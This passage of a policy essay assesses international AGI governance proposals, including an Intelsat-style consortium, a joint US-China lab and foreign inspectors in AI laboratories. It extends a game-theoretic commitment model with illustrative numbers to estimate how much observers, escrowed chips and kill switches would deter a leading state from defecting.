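In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes instead that several countries build AGI together, in an organization modelled on Intelsat, the international body that once ran communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The organization would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it.

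The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

But MacAskill also counts enforcing the agreement as a major decision. The other countries could not reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so they could not formally vote to punish it.

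Their protection would have to come from the physical arrangements. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the organization would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. Each founder would hold a part, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. MacAskill says these measures are there in case the United States builds AGI with its partners and then takes full control of the data centres.

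If the United States expelled its partners' staff, the partners could switch off the machines and refuse to unlock the model. Britain had no such leverage in 1946, when all the plants were on American soil. But American engineers might find a way to disable the switches in their own country before the expulsion. The companies doing the work could also be American, and would know how to train a similar model. Half of the hardware would still be in the United States, so the partners might only delay the American effort.

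MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The proposal also does little for China, the rival with the most to fear. He would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would not agree to that.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would make China an equal partner. They reason that a model costs nothing to copy, so the leader could end the race at any time by sharing its best one, but a country could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. To solve this problem, they propose merging leading companies from both countries, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other laboratory in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and each would get its own version of the model and roughly half of the computing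 power for running it.

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be, or what would happen if its host sent the other country's researchers home. The excluded country would still have a copy of the latest model, and could keep using it if its share of the computing power was within its own borders. The British left Los Alamos with much less. But the copy would soon be out of date if the host kept improving the model alone.

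Either country could also run a secret laboratory alongside the joint one. This would be harder if the country had already committed its best researchers and most of its money to the joint laboratory, but the proposal includes no inspectors to look for a secret one.

### Tripwires and hostages in the proposals

AI Frontiers, MacAskill, and Goldstein and Salib never mention tripwires or hostages, or make the same argument in other words. None of them suggests that expelling an inspector would anger the public in the inspector's home country, or that a government would hesitate to cheat because it might have to harm foreigners. Scher and colleagues and Kokotajlo also look to other punishments, namely sanctions, sabotage and the loss of data centres.

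Plan A resembles an exchange of hostages, with data centres in place of people. But Kokotajlo hopes that it would be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp", whereas a tripwire such as the Berlin garrison that Schelling described deterred an attack by making such a war harder to avoid. Kokotajlo would put the data centres in third countries so that a rival could destroy them with little bloodshed, because missiles landing in Northern Virginia could easily start a world war.

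### The objection about spying

Supporters of Plan A say it would work even if each country expected the other to cheat. The commentator Dave Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that each government would still have to trust the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, according to the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, and important work on physical inspection and other safeguards is behind schedule or has not started. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections under their treaty could leak sensitive information, but think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

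AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would not change much, because AI companies already leak information. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and foreign governments can hack the companies or bribe their staff. Kokotajlo likewise assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all American AI companies.

This reply is only partly convincing. A spy has to steal information in pieces and might get caught, while an inspector could read the records all day with permission. If spying revealed as much as inspection would, governments would also have less need for inspectors, although inspectors' findings would be easier to publish than a spy's.

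Kokotajlo's more direct answer is to give the secrets away. He accepts that publishing American training methods would be a serious concession to China, and thinks it might help persuade China to sign. In return, the United States would lock in its lead in computing power. Companies would keep the model weights private so that terrorists could not remove a model's safeguards.

Sharing methods is also dangerous because a government that learns the best ones, from company publications or from inspectors, can use them in a secret project of its own. Plan A estimates that such a project would take more than a decade, but it could finish sooner if someone discovers a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips.

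AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The precedent shows that bitter rivals can admit each other's inspectors to very sensitive places. But it would be hard for an inspector to check a training run without learning something about training, whereas an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one.

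### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

AI Frontiers says the United States and China might agree to inspections, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or an AI system out of control would hurt both countries wherever it began. Kokotajlo, who is more cautious, believes Chinese leaders currently expect time to be on their side and do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. They might want a deal if they came to fear that risk or realized they could not catch up. Plan A puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent.

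The essay on Plan A's missing procedures doubts that China will feel so threatened. It estimates that the United States leads in AI models by about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. A confident country may see no reason to accept such an intrusive agreement. The Plan A author who replied conceded that this would weaken the case for China signing, but said a smaller American lead would make the United States more interested.

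The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that China is keen on AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The institute argues that American companies would generally obey the rules because American courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This objection is strong against an agreement without inspections but weaker against whole-lab inspection, which assumes that both sides want to cheat. However, a government that intended to cheat would also try to limit what the inspectors saw.

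Even a successful agreement might not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years. Partly for this reason, Plan A is designed to finish its work within a decade or two.

Actual diplomacy is far less ambitious. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments then agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. In July, Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding, enforceable agreements were probably not possible yet. He recommended that each country improve its own safety work while sharing some information about threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities.

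Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word. But he thinks officials can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. That would give each government some idea of what the other was doing, though much less than an inspector in the building could.

He also warns against letting China trade promises on safety for looser American chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make AI safer. Heeding that warning would rule out one of the more obvious bargains for getting inspectors into Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, in case both countries come to want one.

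## How much foreign observers would add to the cost of defection

Most of the inspection proposals rely on punishments, such as sanctions or sabotage, that a government could impose without having sent an inspector. Observers add to deterrence only if they make such a punishment more likely or more damaging. Patell and Guest's formal model of promises about AI helps show how much observers might add.

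### The restraint model

The model has two players: a leading state on course to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival. The leading state is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by using the advantage to crush the rival, or aggressive, meaning it would gain from doing so. The leading state knows which type it is, but the rival knows only the odds of each. The game has three steps.

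1. The leading state promises restraint and attaches a penalty, m, to breaking the promise.
2. The rival sees the promise and decides whether to attack before the leading state gains its advantage.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the leading state gains the advantage and either uses it against the rival or holds back.

In the table, c is what each side loses in a war, V is what an aggressive government gains from dominance, and L is what the rival loses if the leading state crushes it. L is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight now than be crushed later.

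| Outcome | Leading state, if restrained | Leading state, if aggressive | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −c | −c | −c |
| The leading state uses its advantage | −m | V − m | −L |
| The leading state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the last step of the game, an aggressive government gets V − m if it breaks the promise and 0 if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if V ≤ m. The rival can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to attack if V ≤ m. If V > m, the rival's only protection is the chance that the government is restrained.

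The rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of government it faces, because both kinds will make it. An aggressive government gets a war if it says nothing and a payoff of at least 0 if it makes the promise. Patell and Guest find one exception, a government so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused. A penalty of at least V + c would deter such a government from making the promise, so any government that did make it would be sincere.

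In this model, a sunk cost doesn't deter an aggressive government from breaking its promise. If the leading state has already incurred m, such a government's payoff at the last step is V − m if it breaks the promise and −m if it keeps it, so it breaks the promise however large m was.

A sunk cost cannot show sincerity here, because the aggressive government has more to gain from being believed. If avoiding a war is worth 30 and dominance is worth 25, a restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 55, because it would avoid the war and also dominate later. The aggressive government would therefore match any amount the restrained one was willing to pay. So China would learn very little about American intentions if the United States spent heavily on housing Chinese observers and rebuilding its laboratories around them.

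### When power and governments change

The leading state chooses at the last step, so V and m have to be measured then. By that point V may have grown and m may have shrunk, which is the power shift problem.

To model the type shift problem, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained government has some chance, p, of turning aggressive before the last step. The rival expects to lose p × L if it waits, where L is its loss from being crushed, and c if it attacks, where c is its loss from a war. It therefore waits only if p ≤ c/L. If the rival would lose 30 in a war and 100 by being crushed, it can tolerate up to a 30 percent chance that the other government will turn aggressive.

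A change of government matters only if the penalty is too small, because even an aggressive successor would keep the promise if m were at least as large as V. But nobody can know how much a later president will value dominance, so negotiators could never be sure that the penalty was large enough. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps a little, because it gives the rival fresh evidence of what the other side wants. Observers who had worked in a laboratory for years might provide some of the same evidence.

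### What observers would add to the penalty

Patell and Guest do not discuss observers. What follows extends their model to them, and the numbers are invented.

The leading state hosts the observers. Its expected penalty for defecting is the chance that other countries respond, multiplied by the damage their response would do. If a response would do 40 units of damage, and observers raise the chance of one from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected penalty rises from 20 to 28.

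Observers then change the host's decision only if its expected gain from defecting is between 20 and 28. The host would keep the agreement even without observers if the gain were 15, and would break it despite them if the gain were 50.

Observers may not raise the chance of a response by as much as 0.2. Anger at their treatment probably wouldn't be enough, since in the surveys even attacks on soldiers made the public only modestly more willing to escalate. Better information seems more likely to produce such an increase. If the sending state would respond to 80 percent of the violations it knew about, an overall chance of 0.5 implies that it detects about 63 percent of violations. Observers would have to raise that to about 88 percent for the chance to reach 0.7. That would be difficult, but it wouldn't require anyone to be harmed.

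Observers could never raise the penalty above the damage. If they caught every violation and the sending state still responded to only 80 percent, the penalty would be 32. To raise it further, the sending state would have to make its response more certain. Patell and Guest mention the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. If a participant reported serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. An AI agreement could treat a report from the observers the same way. But a false report could then do serious harm, and the host would have another reason to accuse the observers of bad faith.

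The power shift problem shows up in the damage.

| Damage a response would do | Expected penalty without observers | Expected penalty with observers | Gains for which observers change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 28 | 20 to 28 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Once other countries can no longer hurt the host, it doesn't matter how likely they are to try, so observers may be most useful for early warning. Suppose that without observers, other countries would discover a violation late, when a response would do only 10 units of damage. With a 50% chance that they respond, the expected penalty is 5. If observers reveal the violation while a response would still do 40 units of damage, and raise the chance of a response to 70%, the expected penalty is 28. Most of that increase comes from responding sooner.

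Penalties from different sources also add up. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough but think several together might be. If reputational damage, lost trade and domestic opposition already bring the penalty close to V, an extra 8 units from observers could be enough to deter defection.

### If dominance is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the host knows exactly what defection would bring, but a real government would have to guess. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive host. If the host is sure of achieving it, a penalty of 28 would not deter it. If it thinks it has a 25 percent chance, its expected gain is 25, so it would defect against a penalty of 20 but not against one of 28. Observers, who raise the penalty from 20 to 28, would therefore change the host's decision if it puts its chances between 20 and 28 percent.

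Even this slightly overstates the effect of observers, because it assumes that a response hurts the host whether or not its bid for dominance succeeds. If a response hurts the host only when the bid fails, a host that expects to succeed worries less about it. Observers then change the host's decision only if it puts its chance of success between about 17 and 22 percent.

James Fearon, whose work on tying hands Patell and Guest adapted, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation, so a host has good reason to doubt its chances. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, using a very complicated system that it could never test in real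 conditions. The defender could add decoys or hide submarines in large lakes. If the attacker had near-perfect missile defences, the defender would have more reason to smuggle bombs into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

A lead might not last long either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly. A few months of dominance are worth less than permanent dominance, so V is smaller. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that a country in the lead would not know how large or durable its lead was, so it would be less tempted to do anything dramatic with it.

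If Fearon is right, the damage that other countries could do never falls to zero. If a nuclear response would do 1,000 units of damage, a 2 percent chance of one amounts to an expected penalty of 20, and each extra percentage point adds 10. The garrison in West Berlin may have worked by slightly raising the chance of nuclear war. But it is hard to see why sending fifty scientists home would raise that chance by even one percentage point, since a government that started a nuclear war would probably destroy its own country too.

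The host's decision depends on what its leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than missiles and that tests of their abilities are unreliable, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Fearon's arguments will not restrain a president whose advisers are convinced that dominance is near.

Uncertainty also affects the rival, which can tolerate a 30 percent risk of being crushed in the earlier example. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that dominance is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the leading state would use it. The combined risk is 36 percent, so the rival attacks. If reports from its observers lower the second estimate to 45 percent, the combined risk falls to 27 percent and the rival waits. Observers could prevent a war this way even if they added nothing to the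 penalty for defection. The reports would have to be believable, though, and an aggressive host would try to make a good impression on the observers.

### The host's four options

A host that wants to defect has to deal with the observers, whether by sending them home, moving the work, restricting their access or detaining them. How much this hurts the host depends on which option it chooses and when it acts.

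The host could expel the observers politely, by thanking them for their work and cancelling their visas. This would cause little public anger, but it would warn the host's rivals. If they could still hurt the host, it would risk the full 40 units of damage, as well as losing any observers of its own abroad. If it waited until its lead was decisive, the same expulsion might do it almost no harm. A host that planned to defect would therefore try to keep the observers happy for as long as possible, and an agreement that punished only expulsion would give it plenty of time to build that lead.

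**Moving the work elsewhere.** The host could leave the observers where they were and train the forbidden model at another site. It would need to pay for a second set of chips and staff, and accept slower progress and the risk of a leak. But it would face no penalty until someone found out, and by then its lead might be too large for a response to hurt it much.

The observers could even weaken deterrence. If their reassuring reports led other governments to spend less on spying, the chance of a response might fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the penalty from 20 to 16.

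How easy this would be depends on whether anyone is tracking the host's chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before a country moved AI chips anywhere, and broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. Inspectors might also have to be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. These rules would make it hard to divert declared chips, but not chips that the host had never declared. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a scheme for checking data centres, acknowledges that the scheme would fail if a government and its companies could build sites the other side didn't know about, and leaves that problem to be solved politically.

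*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic. It argues that other countries would notice a superintelligence project because it would need such large data centres and so much electricity and staff. It accepts that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes the worst on both points, but still concludes that countries could learn to verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its plan relies mainly on special hardware in the data centres, with human inspectors checking that nobody has tampered with it.

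The host could keep the observers in the building but show them a little less each month, in the kind of small steps Schelling warned about. Together these steps could lower the chance of a response from 0.7 back to 0.5, and the penalty from 28 back to 20.

Other countries could still respond effectively at this stage, since a host would probably start restricting access before it had a decisive lead, but it would be difficult to get them to act. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage recommends a range of responses of increasing severity, each with a clear trigger. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a sealed container of AI chips has to stay in contact with the other side. If it loses contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner must automatically bring it in for inspection. A similar rule for people might require the company to stop its largest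 training run if an observer could not enter a room for 48 hours, and to keep it stopped until the observer could. This would annoy the company but be much less serious than sanctions, so other governments might insist on it.

**Detaining the observers** would be the most provocative option. The host might hold them as alleged spies to stop them from reporting, or keep them in the building to discourage an air strike, as the Bosnian Serbs did with peacekeepers. It would have to expect diplomatic isolation, and many of its other foreign researchers would probably leave if they could.

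Detaining the observers could raise or lower the penalty. Public anger might raise the chance of a response from 0.7 to 0.8, and the penalty to 32. But the observers' government might hold back for fear of getting them killed. If that reduced the chance to 0.6, the penalty would fall to 24. A host has most reason to detain observers while it still fears an attack, and therefore before its lead is decisive. After that, it would have little need for captives, and their government would have little power to get them back.

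Moving the work seems the most attractive of the four options for a careful host, because it delays the response and needs no confrontation. Observers in a known laboratory can also do less about it than about the other three.

### Chips held in another country

The host loses little of its own when observers leave, so it might pledge something it values more. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, where an independent third party would hold them and return them only if the United States kept its promise. As before, this works in their model only if the forfeited assets are worth at least as much as dominance.

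They see three difficulties. The first is deciding when to return the assets. If the agreement sets a date, an aggressive government can wait for it, collect its property and then break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to avoid this problem. The United States could permanently keep many of its chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run AI systems. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would therefore benefit from them continuously, but only while it kept its promise. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that rewards tend to work best when they are arranged this way.

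The second difficulty is how much to pledge, because a forfeit large enough to deter defection is politically unrealistic. The power shift problem makes this worse. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the forfeit as the economy grows, or choosing something that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. But a president seems very unlikely to give up world domination to recover an artefact, even one as valued as the Declaration of Independence.

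Keeping a fixed share of all the host's AI chips abroad would be more sensible than keeping a fixed number there. If half were always abroad, the host would stand to lose more as the industry grew, and newer chips would replace obsolete ones. But someone would have to verify the total, and secret chips at home would weaken this arrangement just as they weaken inspection.

The third difficulty is that the host might take the chips back by force, using the same advantage it was about to use against its rivals. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that whoever holds the chips could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack coming, perhaps with kill switches. The host would then have to strike its rival and the data centre at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone. A country with a decisive advantage might still manage it.

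Some country also has to be willing to hold the chips and, if necessary, destroy them. A small ally that depended on the United States for its defence might not dare, just as Britain did not dare to withhold its uranium after the war. A rival would be more willing, but the United States would worry that the rival might invent a violation or copy the models running on the chips.

Chips abroad and observers would work better together than separately. Suppose the forfeit adds 30 units to the damage from a response, bringing it to 70. The expected penalty is then 35 without observers and 49 with them. The observers now add 14 units, compared with 8 before, because the information they provide leads to a larger punishment. But if the host had to choose only one, the chips would add more, raising the penalty from 20 to 35 without any observers.

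Moving the chips abroad may not be necessary. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which countries develop AI only in large data centres at known locations, and run their military AI in containers that they can move and hide. A country that started to leave the agreement would expose its AI development to attack but keep the forces it needed to defend itself. This should be easier for a government to accept than handing over property. But a threat to bomb another great power's data centres is less believable than a threat to switch off chips on one's own soil. Mueller also warns that the American AI industry is so large, and has so much spare capacity, that making it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone would be hard. Much of it belongs to private companies that would object.

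### Could any commitment survive such stakes?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any of this would be enough. They argue that a commitment works if it changes a state's incentives enough to make keeping its word the best choice, whatever the other side does. They think no realistic commitment between states can do that when a state's survival is at stake. In Patell and Guest's terms, they think V is too large for any m to match.

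This seems right if the host is certain that defecting will make it dominant or that keeping the agreement will destroy it, but less convincing if the host is unsure. A 5 percent chance of dominance is worth much less than dominance, and a realistic penalty might outweigh it. Rendall and colleagues also mention that very advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, perhaps including ones that are impossible today. But countries would need the commitments before they trusted each other to build such AI.

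Katzke and Futerman see agreements as possible. They argue that racing to build superintelligence would be so dangerous that states would prefer to hold back if others did too. The race could start a war, the winner could lose control of its own system, and whoever controlled the system could overthrow the winner's government. They illustrate this with a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

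With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too. In this game, observers only have to convince each government that the other is probably complying, not punish anyone. Even imperfect inspection could do that. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be enough to enforce an agreement.

The conclusion depends heavily on the expected payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 12, a country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and observers would be useful only if someone acted on their reports. So the disagreement with advocates of racing is mostly about whether winning would be good for the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice between racing and pausing, and calculates how bad racing would have to be for a country before pausing was in its own interest.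 It also distinguishes the country in front, which can pause from a position of strength, from the one behind, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. That is a reason to put observers in both countries' laboratories.

Katzke and Futerman give another example of how this might work. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build one, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds one. But if American observers in Chinese laboratories could reassure it enough to lower the 20 percent estimate to 5 percent, the United States would be safer holding back.

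This applies only to an agreement not to build superintelligence. Once a country has built one and kept control of it, many of the dangers that made racing unattractive have passed, and the country has to decide whether to use it against others. That decision again depends on whether V is larger than m, and by then there may be nobody left who could respond to a warning from the observers.
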